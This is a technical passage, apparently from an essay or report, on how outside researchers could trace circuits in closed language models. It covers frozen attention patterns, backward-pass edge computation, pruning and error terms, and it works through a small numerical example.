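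Within these limits, the edges are exact because the frozen model's slope is the same everywhere. A derivative of the original model gives the slope at only one point, so it becomes less accurate as the change grows. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, made the same point about an earlier version of the approach, which did not need to approximate any nonlinear function. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the effects as exact given the attention patterns and normalization denominators.

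An outside researcher can also use the equation to test an interface. If the contributions to a feature don't sum to its preactivation, something that should have been held fixed probably wasn't.

### Exporting the patterns

An interface can hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators constant by exporting them, by applying stop-gradients inside the model, or by clamping them during a forward pass. The model's owner would have to do very different things to support each method.

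Exporting means the interface returns the recorded values and the researcher rebuilds the frozen model elsewhere. Gemma 2 2B has 8 attention heads in each of its 26 layers, and each head's pattern has one weight for every pair of positions. At two bytes per weight, the patterns for a prompt of $n$ tokens take 26 × 8 × 2 × $n^2$ bytes, or 416 $n^2$. The table compares this with the size of the MLP inputs and outputs, which grows linearly with prompt length.

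| Prompt length | Attention patterns | MLP inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 1.7 MB | 15 MB |
| 576 tokens | 138 MB | 138 MB |
| 1,000 tokens | 416 MB | 240 MB |
| 10,000 tokens | 42 GB | 2.4 GB |

The prompt in the last row is slightly longer than Gemma 2's limit of 8,192 tokens, but many commercial models accept far longer ones. Half of each pattern is empty because a token can't attend to later ones, and leaving out the empty half would reduce 42 gigabytes to 21. Larger models have more heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 to Gemma's 208, so its patterns take about five times as much space. The normalization denominators add only about 2 megabytes for 10,000 tokens, since Gemma 2 2B normalizes four times per layer and once at the end, which comes to 105 numbers per token.

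For the short prompts that researchers usually trace, the attention patterns are small enough to export. They show how much weight each position received, but tracing a feature through a head also requires the head's OV matrix, which is part of the model's weights. Researchers already have these matrices for an open model, but a closed model's owner would have to release them or do the calculation on the researchers' behalf.

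### Stop-gradients inside the model

The software can also do the calculation where the patterns already are, by running the model normally and treating the patterns as constants only when it computes derivatives. Hanna and Ameisen do this with PyTorch's `.detach()`, which removes a value from the derivative calculation. They detach the patterns and the normalization denominators and leave the OV matrices attached.

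This method doesn't even require the patterns to exist as stored objects. A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. By the product rule, its derivative with respect to any earlier number $z$ in the model has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial z} = \sum_j A_{ij} \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial z} + \sum_j \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial z}\, v_j$$

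The first sum is the OV path with the pattern held constant, which is what circuit tracing needs. The second is the effect of $z$ on the pattern. The model computes the pattern from vectors called queries and keys, so $z$ can affect it only through them. Applying stop-gradients to the queries and keys therefore makes the second sum zero and leaves the first unchanged, which gives the same derivatives as detaching the pattern.

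The difference matters because fast attention code never stores the full attention pattern. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, computes the pattern in small blocks, discarding each after use, and recomputes them from the queries and keys in the backward pass. The software therefore has no complete pattern to detach or return, and an owner who promised to export patterns would have to switch to slower code whose memory use grows with the square of the prompt's length. If the cut is at the queries and keys, the owner can keep the fast code. It takes queries, keys and values as separate inputs and returns a separate derivative for each, so the software can discard the derivatives for queries and keys.

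Holding attention patterns fixed also means that attribution doesn't have to account for the other steps a model uses to compute them, such as Gemma 2's cap on attention scores or Qwen3's normalization of queries and keys.

Normalization needs its own solution because the same vector appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Stopping the gradient at the input would also block the path through the numerator, which the researcher wants to follow. The software has to compute the denominator as a separate step and apply the stop-gradient there. This is a small code change, but in a closed model the owner has to make it or let the researcher's code make it.

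### Clamping during a forward run

Stop-gradients affect only derivatives, so when a researcher changes a feature and reruns the forward pass, the queries and keys change, and so do the attention patterns. To prevent this, the software has to substitute the patterns from the unmodified run, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their interventions.

Clamping can also work with fast attention code. The software saves the queries and keys from the unmodified run and combines them with the values from the modified run, which reproduces the original attention pattern exactly. For Gemma 2 2B, the saved vectors take about 160 kilobytes per token. At 10,000 tokens that is 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 42 gigabytes for the patterns, and all of it can stay on the owner's machines.

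### What the frozen graph leaves out

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between two positions but not why the model attended to one position rather than another.

Holding attention patterns and normalization fixed sometimes hides little of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". In Qwen3 14B's graph, features for "accountant" promoted features for "an", which promoted the output. Suppressing the "accountant" features made the models worse at choosing "an". The frozen patterns didn't hide the decisive step because it took place at the last token, where the "accountant" features were already active.

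In other cases the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already supplied the N, so the model had to produce "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show.

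They also found many prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which shows only that the model produced the name because it occurred earlier. Research on much smaller models had already explained this behaviour, known as induction. An attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and here "Sally" had followed "Aunt". Freezing the attention pattern leaves this part out of the explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

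The other failure is more serious because nobody could guess the mechanism in advance. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph traces the answer to features at option B but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated manually and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only conjecture how the features directed attention.

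This is a problem for anyone auditing a model, because a graph can be exact and account for most of the output yet omit the step that decided the answer. Better access to the frozen attention patterns and normalization values wouldn't help.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing explanation. Their method relies on the attention score, the number a head computes for a pair of positions before it converts the scores into weights. Leaving aside position encodings, the score is

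$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is looking (the query side), $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it might attend to (the key side), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. If a dictionary describes each residual stream vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

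The index $i$ runs over query-side features, $j$ runs over key-side features, and $v$ is a feature's decoder vector. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Sorting them by size shows which combinations of features raised or lowered the score. The sorting is essential because 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs per head.

The researcher must also know which heads to examine, which a transcoder graph doesn't show. An edge between features ten layers apart may pass through any sequence of heads. If each layer has 8 heads and the edge can also skip the layer's attention, there are 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They could then divide each edge into shares for that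 layer's heads, which they call head loadings.

They tried several dictionaries for this purpose and settled on SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. The alternatives, which reconstruct the output of attention, accumulated more error from layer to layer. But without transcoders, edges have to pass through the original MLPs, so the edges are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

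On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this version of the graph shows two steps. At the first "Sally", heads match "first name" features with features for a title that precedes a name. This carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which then has features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads, and the model named other aunts instead.

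They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. Freezing attention patterns can therefore make a mechanism look more fragile than it is in the running model.

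For the multiple-choice question, the method confirmed that "correct answer" features on the key side attract attention, and attract more of it when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. It remains unclear how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error terms obscure their inputs from other tokens.

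Knowing which head carried an edge can be as important as knowing why it attended. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the decisive features receive input from "banana" features, and the answers are explained by which heads carry that input, not by differences between the inputs. One set of heads attends when the colour matches the fruit, and another attends when it doesn't. Changing the colour features on the query side was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

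The method explains attention scores, but a position's final attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions the token can attend to. Researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode position, which makes $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between two tokens and complicates the calculation.

Compared with the original procedure, Kamath and colleagues' version requires more from the model:

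- recordings of the residual stream at every layer, to train the SAEs
- each head's QK and OV matrices, or a routine that applies them to vectors the researcher chooses
- the attention weights for the pairs of positions under study
- a backward pass through the original MLPs
- a way to change what a single head reads on its query or key side, for the tests

The matrices are the most sensitive item, and the owner could probably keep them private. Once the query side and the normalization denominators are fixed, an attention score is linear in the key-side residual stream. A backward pass from one score therefore gives the contribution of every key-side feature. Repeating the pass with one query-side feature at a time gives the contribution of each pair of query-side and key-side features.

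*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) presents ACC++, a method that needs no dictionary. It uses a single forward pass to identify the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. The model's owner therefore doesn't have to run a backward pass, but the method still needs attention weights because it finds those signals by analysing the head's QK matrix.

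### Replacing the attention layers

Another fix is to train a sparse substitute for attention, just as transcoders are trained to replace MLPs. One design, described on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, is the multitoken transcoder, whose features move information using combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. Training one requires those patterns for the whole training text. For Gemma 2 2B and 1,000-token passages, they would add as much as 416 kilobytes per token to the 240 already needed for the MLPs.

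*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). A Lorsa layer learns to predict the original attention layer's output from the same input. It has its own queries and keys, so it computes its own attention patterns. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and its Lorsa replacement has about 32,000, of which 128 are active for each token. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, much like a feature.

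Lorsa's large number of heads addresses a problem that QK attributions leave open. Models seem to spread some attention behaviours over several heads, as they spread concepts over neurons, so a single head's pattern can be misleading. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread over several original heads. In automated tests on the small model Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, tying in 15 of 24 comparisons and doing better in 6.

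Lorsa has significant weaknesses. Most of its heads never become active. Groups of heads share the same query and key weights, because performance fell when He and colleagues tried to simplify those weights. This sharing makes it uncertain whether each head can be understood separately. Lorsa's replacement for Llama 3.1 8B is also large, with about 512 million parameters per layer, or 16 billion over all 32 layers, twice as many as the model itself.

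For a closed model, though, Lorsa has the advantage that the recordings a transcoder requires already contain almost all of Lorsa's training data. Adding an MLP's input and output gives the residual stream that enters the next attention layer. Subtracting that from the next MLP's input gives the attention output, with some loss of precision. The first layer also needs the token embeddings. The one new condition is that the researcher has to keep whole passages together instead of shuffling individual tokens, because attention draws on earlier tokens. He et al. sampled from 800 million tokens per model, in passages of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama.

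OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, next combined it with transcoders in February 2026, according to the group's software package, *Llamascopium*. The results are what the group calls complete replacement models, which use sparse substitutes for both the attention layers and the MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that visitors to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads appear as separate nodes, and selecting one shows the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

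A complete replacement model could reduce the access that tracing requires. Every node reads from the residual stream and writes to it, and no edge has to pass through an original head. In principle, a researcher could calculate the edges between features from the substitutes' matrices and the recorded denominators, without the model's OV matrices or a backward pass through it. The explanation of attention would then describe Lorsa's patterns, which needn't match the original's. He and colleagues found that Lorsa's QK circuits are not simply copies of the model's, so a researcher would still have to confirm the explanation by intervening on the original model.

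## Backward passes and the edges of the graph

Even with attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, researchers still have to find a constant for every edge of the attribution graph, which combines many routes through the attention heads. They compute the edges with backward passes, each of which gives all the edges into one target.

### The edge formula

Suppose a source feature $s$ reads from the residual stream at layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature $t$ reads at a later layer $\ell_t$, at the same token position or a later one. In slightly different notation, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from $s$ to $t$ as

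$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top}\, J^{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ and $e_t$ are again the source's activation and the target's encoder vector, and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The frozen Jacobian $J^{\ell}$ converts a change in the MLP output at layer $\ell$, at the source's position, into the resulting change in the vector that the target reads. "Frozen" means that the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the outputs of all the MLPs in between stay constant.

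The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer feature writes to several of them. If the source is at layer 3 and the target reads at layer 10, only the seven decoder vectors for layers 3 to 9 enter the sum. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has a single term. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, still uses the formula for cross-layer transcoders.

Other kinds of edges need only small changes. If the source is a token embedding or an error term, its own vector replaces $a_s d_s^{\ell}$ and enters the residual stream at only one point. If the target is an output token, the token's unembedding vector, which converts the final residual stream into that token's logit, replaces the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary. This removes from the edges any effect that raises every logit equally, since such an effect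 doesn't change the probabilities.

Holding the MLP outputs constant restricts each edge to direct effects. The graph already shows influence through an intermediate feature as a path of two edges, so a derivative that also ran through the MLPs would count that influence twice.

### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

The frozen Jacobian $J^{\ell}$ is a sum over all paths from the source's position to the target's. At each attention layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through one head to the same position or a later one. As before, a step through a head multiplies the vector by the OV matrix and the attention weight and divides it by the denominator. Each path contributes the product of the factors from its steps. If the transcoder reads a normalized vector, there is one more division at the end.

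There are far too many paths to list. A backward pass avoids listing them by working down one layer at a time. At each layer, it combines the contributions of all the heads into one vector per position and continues from those vectors.

The backward pass also avoids building the Jacobian. In Gemma 2 2B, the Jacobian for one pair of places in the model would have 2,304 × 2,304 entries, or about 5.3 million. The backward pass computes only the vector-Jacobian product $e_t^{\top} J^{\ell}$, which has 2,304 numbers for each place.

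Adding up the paths can make a connection look weak, because a positive contribution through one head can partly cancel a negative one through another.

### The algorithm

The researcher first runs the prompt through the model with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. The transcoder's encoder shows which features are active. Then, for each target:

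1. The researcher chooses the target's input vector, which is the encoder vector for a feature or the adjusted unembedding vector for an output token.
2. The software injects this vector as a gradient at the place where the target reads. In PyTorch, it can do this by taking the dot product of the vector with the residual stream at that place and calling `.backward()` on the result.
3. The gradient passes down through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The stop-gradients keep it out of the MLPs and the QK circuits.
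4. The software reads the gradient at every earlier layer's MLP output, at every position, and at the token embeddings.
5. It takes the dot product of each gradient with whatever the sources wrote at that place. For a cross-layer feature, it adds up the products for all the layers the feature writes to and multiplies the total by the feature's activation.

The backward pass runs through the original model. The transcoder supplies only the vectors that the researcher injects in step 2 and multiplies by in step 5, so it doesn't have to be inside the model. An outsider could keep the transcoder private, send encoder vectors to the model's owner and receive gradients in return.

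The owner would have to accept any vector the researcher chose, because each of the transcoder's millions of features has its own encoder vector. The researcher could then also use other targets, such as the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors, which gives a graph of why the model preferred one token to the other. The circuit-tracer library has accepted arbitrary vectors of the right size as targets since February 2026, according to Decode Research's *Releases*, the change log of the project that now maintains it.

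### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is small enough to check by hand. The model has two token positions and a residual stream of two numbers. Layer 1 has only an MLP, and layer 2 has one attention head followed by an MLP. The target feature has encoder vector (3, 1) and reads the input of layer 2's MLP at position 2.

At position 2, the head gives weight 0.6 to position 1 and 0.4 to position 2 itself. Its OV matrix halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The denominators are 2 at both positions before attention and 4 at position 2 before the encoder.

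Position 1 has two sources, the embedding (0, 2) and a layer-1 feature with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0). Position 2 has two more, the embedding (1, 1) and a layer-1 error term of (0.4, −0.8).

The backward pass starts from (3, 1) and divides by 4, which gives (0.75, 0.25). This is the gradient at position 2 just after attention. One copy continues down the residual stream unchanged. The other goes through the head, where the OV matrix turns it into (0.375, 0.25). For position 1, the software multiplies this by 0.6 / 2, which gives (0.1125, 0.075). For position 2, it multiplies by 0.4 / 2, which gives (0.075, 0.05), and adds the copy from the residual stream to get (0.825, 0.3). The edges are the dot products of these gradients with the source vectors:

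| Source | Position | Vector written | Gradient there | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 2 × (1, 0) | (0.1125, 0.075) | 0.225 |
| Embedding | 1 | (0, 2) | (0.1125, 0.075) | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.825, 0.3) | 1.125 |
| Error term | 2 | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.825, 0.3) | 0.09 |

The edges sum to 1.59, the same number a forward calculation gives. After layer 1, the residual stream is (2, 2) at position 1 and (1.4, 0.2) at position 2. Dividing both by 2 and taking the weighted average gives (0.88, 0.64), which the OV matrix turns into (0.44, 0.64). Adding this to position 2 gives (1.84, 0.84), and dividing by 4 gives (0.46, 0.21). The encoder then computes 3 × 0.46 + 0.21 = 1.59.

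The largest edge, 1.125 from the second embedding, is the sum of two paths, with 1.0 coming straight down the residual stream and 0.125 coming through the head. The edge of 0.15 from the first embedding excludes any contribution that embedding made to activating the layer-1 feature, which would appear as a separate edge from the embedding to the feature.

### Why the gradient of a loss won't do

Every laboratory that trains language models already runs backward passes, but circuit tracing needs different gradients from the ones computed in training, so an owner could not simply return those. In training, a backward pass starts from the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and runs through every part of the model, including the MLPs and the attention patterns.

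Such a pass shows roughly how sensitive the final prediction is to each internal value. It doesn't show how one feature affects another, because it starts from the output. Starting from a feature instead would still leave the nonlinear parts in the derivative, so the result would be accurate only for small changes.

The normalization steps cause a more striking problem. If everything added to a residual stream vector doubled, the denominator would double too, and the normalized vector would stay the same. An ordinary derivative includes this effect, so the contributions it assigns to a feature that reads the normalized vector sum to zero or nearly zero, whatever the feature's actual input. If the denominator is held constant, the contributions sum to the feature's input, as in the example.

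Attention also distorts ordinary gradients. Models often show self-repair, in which one part of the computation compensates for a change in another, and *GIM* (2025) reports that self-repair in attention can affect the gradient. The frozen backward pass avoids this because it takes no derivative through the attention pattern.

Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another prompt and reruns the model to see what changes, so each replacement takes its own forward pass. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes how to use ordinary gradients to approximate all the replacements at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. It helps researchers decide where to look, but an interface that returned only ordinary gradients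 would not support circuit tracing.

### What a graph costs

Each target needs one backward pass, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features. Based on the averages for the largest dictionaries, a 64-token prompt has about 5,600 active features in the 18-layer model and about 15,000 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To limit the work, the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues computes edges into at most 7,500 features by default. It also includes the most likely output tokens as targets, stopping at ten tokens or when their combined probability reaches 95%, whichever comes first. The library processes 256 targets at a time, so a full graph takes about 30 batched passes. Hanna and Ameisen report that times with this limit range from a few seconds for Qwen3 0.6B to a minute or two for Qwen3 14B.

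The backward passes take little compute partly because the gradient skips much of the model. It uses only the matrices in the OV circuits, which hold about 9% of the weights in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, based on the dimensions in Google's report. For a 64-token prompt, 7,500 backward passes through these matrices require roughly as much arithmetic as running the whole model forward on 44,000 tokens. Customers of commercial models routinely send prompts longer than 44,000 tokens. The computation is therefore minor for a model's owner, and the obstacle is the need for software that can run this kind of backward pass.

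Moving the gradients between machines is more demanding. For Gemma 2 2B and a 64-token prompt, the gradients from one target take up to 8 megabytes at two bytes per number. For 7,500 targets, they could approach 60 gigabytes. If the owner's machine computes the dot products, it only has to send the edges. With 7,500 features, 1,664 error terms and 64 tokens as sources for each target, that is about 69 million numbers, or 140 megabytes. But the owner's machine then needs the transcoder's vectors for the active features, so the researcher gives up some of the privacy that the other arrangement offers.

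Doubling a prompt's length doubles the number of active features and roughly doubles the compute each pass takes. The table of edges grows with the square of the length. At Haiku's average of 235 features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 active features and more than 50 billion pairs of them, although only pairs in the right order can have an edge.

Researchers deal with this by building the graph adaptively. The software first computes the edges into the output tokens. It then estimates which features most influence the output, computes the edges into those, updates its estimates and repeats until it reaches the limit. Ameisen and colleagues treat features whose inputs they have not yet computed as error terms, with no known causes. A feature outside the limit can still appear as a source, but the graph does not include the edges into it.

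Adaptive building means the researcher can't submit all the targets in advance, because each choice depends on earlier results. If the researcher's software makes the choices, it has to send the model's owner a request for each batch, up to about 30 per graph. This is manageable, but the owner has to keep the recorded run in memory between requests. Running the whole loop on the owner's machine avoids these exchanges.

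*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a procedure that has a narrower purpose and needs much less computation, isolating a subgraph in a single backward pass. Because one pass yields only one gradient at each place, it can identify features that matter to the output but can't give a separate set of inputs for each feature.

### Pruning

Even 7,500 features are too many for a person to read, so the software prunes the finished table of edges. Pruning needs no further access to the model.

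It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the worked example, the second embedding would have a share of 71%, the feature 14%, the first embedding 9% and the error term 6%. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If the matrix $S$ contains all the shares, the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes is

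$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is the strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The default settings keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the most influential edges that account for 98%. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

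The thresholds are arbitrary, and they change what a reader sees. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. A drawback of taking absolute values is that two large edges that cancel each other count as two strong influences.

There is some evidence that pruning removes the parts of the graph that matter least. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first one off. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, the graph for a feature that responds to reflections had one dominant source. Suppressing that source removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two features whose edges were about 1% as strong left all 85 images unchanged.

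### Computing the same edges without gradients

Circuit tracing needs the linear map from sources to targets in the frozen model. A backward pass is a convenient way to get it, but you can also compute the same edges from forward runs or from the weights.

To use forward runs, the researcher clamps the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs at their recorded values. The software then adds a source's decoder vectors to the MLP outputs they write to, runs the model and records how much the input to each later MLP changes. The edge is the dot product of that change with a target's encoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation. In the worked example, adding (1, 0) at position 1 raises the target's input by 0.1125, and multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 0.225, as before.

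Clamping the MLP outputs is essential. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a cross-layer feature's decoder vectors at every layer of an ordinary run can count its effect twice, because later MLPs respond to the first addition, and that response may be what the later decoder vectors represent. Clamping prevents this response. A single run can then include all of the feature's decoder vectors, because a target at layer 10 receives only what the feature wrote at earlier layers.

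Ameisen and colleagues mention the agreement between the two calculations as a limitation of their experiments. An intervention that freezes attention and clamps the MLP outputs up to the layer where the target reads is guaranteed to confirm a direct edge, so it can't test whether the original model works as the graph describes. The guarantee is useful, however, when the researcher wants to compute the edges themselves.

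A forward run gives all the edges out of one source, while a backward pass gives all the edges into one target. This makes the forward method less efficient. It needs separate runs for error terms and embeddings, which are sources but never targets. For a 64-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B, that means 1,728 extra runs, unless the researcher injects all the error terms together and learns only their combined effect. The forward method also can't start at the output and work back through the influential features, so the researcher has to run every active feature or guess in advance which ones will matter.

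Rounding can also erase a small injected vector when the software adds it to a much larger residual stream in 16-bit arithmetic. To avoid this, the software can use more precise numbers or send the injected vector through the frozen model with everything else set to zero.

The third method multiplies out the paths directly. For two features at the same position with no attention head in between, Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors. For a connection through a head, they multiply the encoder vector by the transpose of the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight. The result acts as a new encoder vector one step further back, and they repeat from there. They note that this is the same as multiplying each input by its gradient. In the worked example, the path from the feature through the head is 2 × 0.6 / (2 × 4) × (3 × 0.5), which is again 0.225.

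Following individual paths shows which heads carried the influence, but there are too many paths to follow. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the strongest ones at each step, so their edges can omit many small contributions. Adding up all the paths at each layer would include these contributions, and amounts to writing the backward pass by hand.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also traces backward without gradients, using the weights and one forward pass. Its nodes are whole heads and MLPs, so it doesn't need a transcoder. On models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores for how strongly components interact predicted the damage from cutting the connections between them, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within a layer.

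They also found a case where contribution was a poor guide to importance. On a task whose circuit other researchers had already established, components in the earliest layer received high credit even on matched prompts with the task removed, while the credit of the components that mattered for the task dropped sharply. A transcoder graph may have the same problem, because a feature that is active on almost every prompt can have large, exact edges without explaining the particular answer. Comparing the graph with one for a similar prompt would help identify such features.

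| Method | What one calculation gives | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | All edges into one target | Stop-gradients, injection of a chosen vector at any MLP input, gradients at all earlier layers and positions |
| Forward run | All edges out of one source | Clamped patterns, denominators and MLP outputs, injection of a chosen vector at any MLP output, readings of later MLP inputs |
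| Weights | One path, or one layer of all paths | OV matrices, embedding and unembedding matrices, recorded patterns and denominators |

Of the three, the weights are the least likely to be available for a closed model. The owner would have to release the model's OV matrices, which in Gemma 2 2B contain about 184 million numbers, roughly 7% of the parameters. The other two methods don't require the owner to release any weights.

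The choice between a frozen backward pass and forward runs with clamping depends largely on the owner's software. A system that serves customers only has to run the model forward, and it may use fast code that can't compute derivatives. Adding a frozen backward pass could then be a substantial project. Forward runs with clamping require overwriting internal values, which researchers also need to do to test a graph, so an owner who had already built that ability could support edge computation with little extra work. On long prompts with tens of thousands of active features, however, being able to work back from the output would probably justify building the backward pass.

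## Error terms and the need for the model's true activations

A backward pass gives the gradient at every MLP output, but an edge's weight is the product of that gradient and the vector the source wrote there. For features, the researcher already has these vectors, because they are the transcoder's decoder vectors scaled by the feature activations. Computing the vector for an error term requires the model's true MLP output, because the error is the difference between that output and the transcoder's reconstruction on the same prompt.

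### What an error term contains

At layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, the error term is

$$\varepsilon^{\ell}_{p} = y^{\ell}_{p} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{p}$$

where $y^{\ell}_{p}$ is the true MLP output and $\hat{y}^{\ell}_{p}$ is the reconstruction from the features that the encoder finds in the original model's own MLP inputs. With a cross-layer transcoder, an error term at layer 10 therefore depends on ten recorded MLP inputs and one recorded MLP output, all from the same run.

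In the previous section's worked example, the error term at position 2 was (0.4, −0.8). No feature was active there, so the reconstruction was zero and the error term was the entire MLP output. If a feature had written (0.5, −0.6) at that position, the error term would have shrunk to (−0.1, −0.2).

Nothing else the researcher has can replace the MLP's true output. The transcoder can't supply it, since the error is the part the transcoder failed to predict. An average error from other text won't work either, because the error terms are unique to the given input, as Hanna and Ameisen note. Subtracting successive MLP inputs fails, as subtracting layer-boundary vectors does, because the difference mixes MLP and attention outputs.

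### How far the replacement model drifts

The replacement model runs without error terms. It computes its own attention patterns, and its transcoder reads residual stream vectors that the replacement model produced. After the first imperfect reconstruction, these vectors differ from the ones the transcoder was trained on, which tends to make the next reconstruction worse.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the typical error vector is about a third as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku. Both figures are for a transcoder that reads the original model's activations, so they don't include compounding errors. When errors compound, the replacement model's top token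 matches the 18-layer model's on only 50% of the test prompts. The match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, because the test left out the most confident predictions.

The drift doesn't always ruin the output. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, added no error terms and compared the results on 512 prompts. The images kept their composition, object placement and general style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A language model can tolerate less of this kind of approximation, because a small change in the logits can produce a different word.

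The local replacement model avoids the drift by adding the error terms back, which the software can do without inserting them one by one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes a local replacement model as one that passes information to the CLT but preserves the original MLP outputs. The backward pass works this way too, and the error terms enter only as sources when the software computes the edges.

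### Measuring how much the features explain

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Both use the rescaled edges from the pruning algorithm and its matrix $B$, which gives the total strength of the paths between any two nodes. Token embeddings and error terms have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other.

For an output token $o$ and the set $E$ of embeddings, the replacement score is

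$$R = \sum_{e \in E} B_{o,e}$$

A path counts towards $R$ only if it traces back to the prompt through features. The remainder, $1 - R$, comes from error terms.

The completeness score gives partial credit. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from features and embeddings. The score averages this share over all the features and the output token, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

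$$C = \frac{\sum_{v} B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_{v} B_{o,v}}$$

The output token has a weight of 1. If the target in the worked example were the output, 6% of its input would come from the error term, and the replacement score would be 0.94. The completeness score would be slightly higher, at 0.95, because the layer-1 feature gets all its input from an embedding.

The two scores can be far apart for the same graph. Both describe a random walk back from the output, in which the probability of each step is proportional to its share. The replacement score $R$ is the probability that the walk ends at a prompt token, and the completeness score $C$ is the proportion of steps that avoid an error term. The formulas imply that $1 - C = (1 - R)/n$, where $n$ is the average number of steps in the walk. A graph with longer walks therefore needs a higher completeness score to have the same replacement score.

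*Cross-Layer TopK* reports recent averages for Qwen3-8B-Base over 100 prompts. It compares four ways of choosing which features are active, using CLTs of the same size:

| Selection of active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
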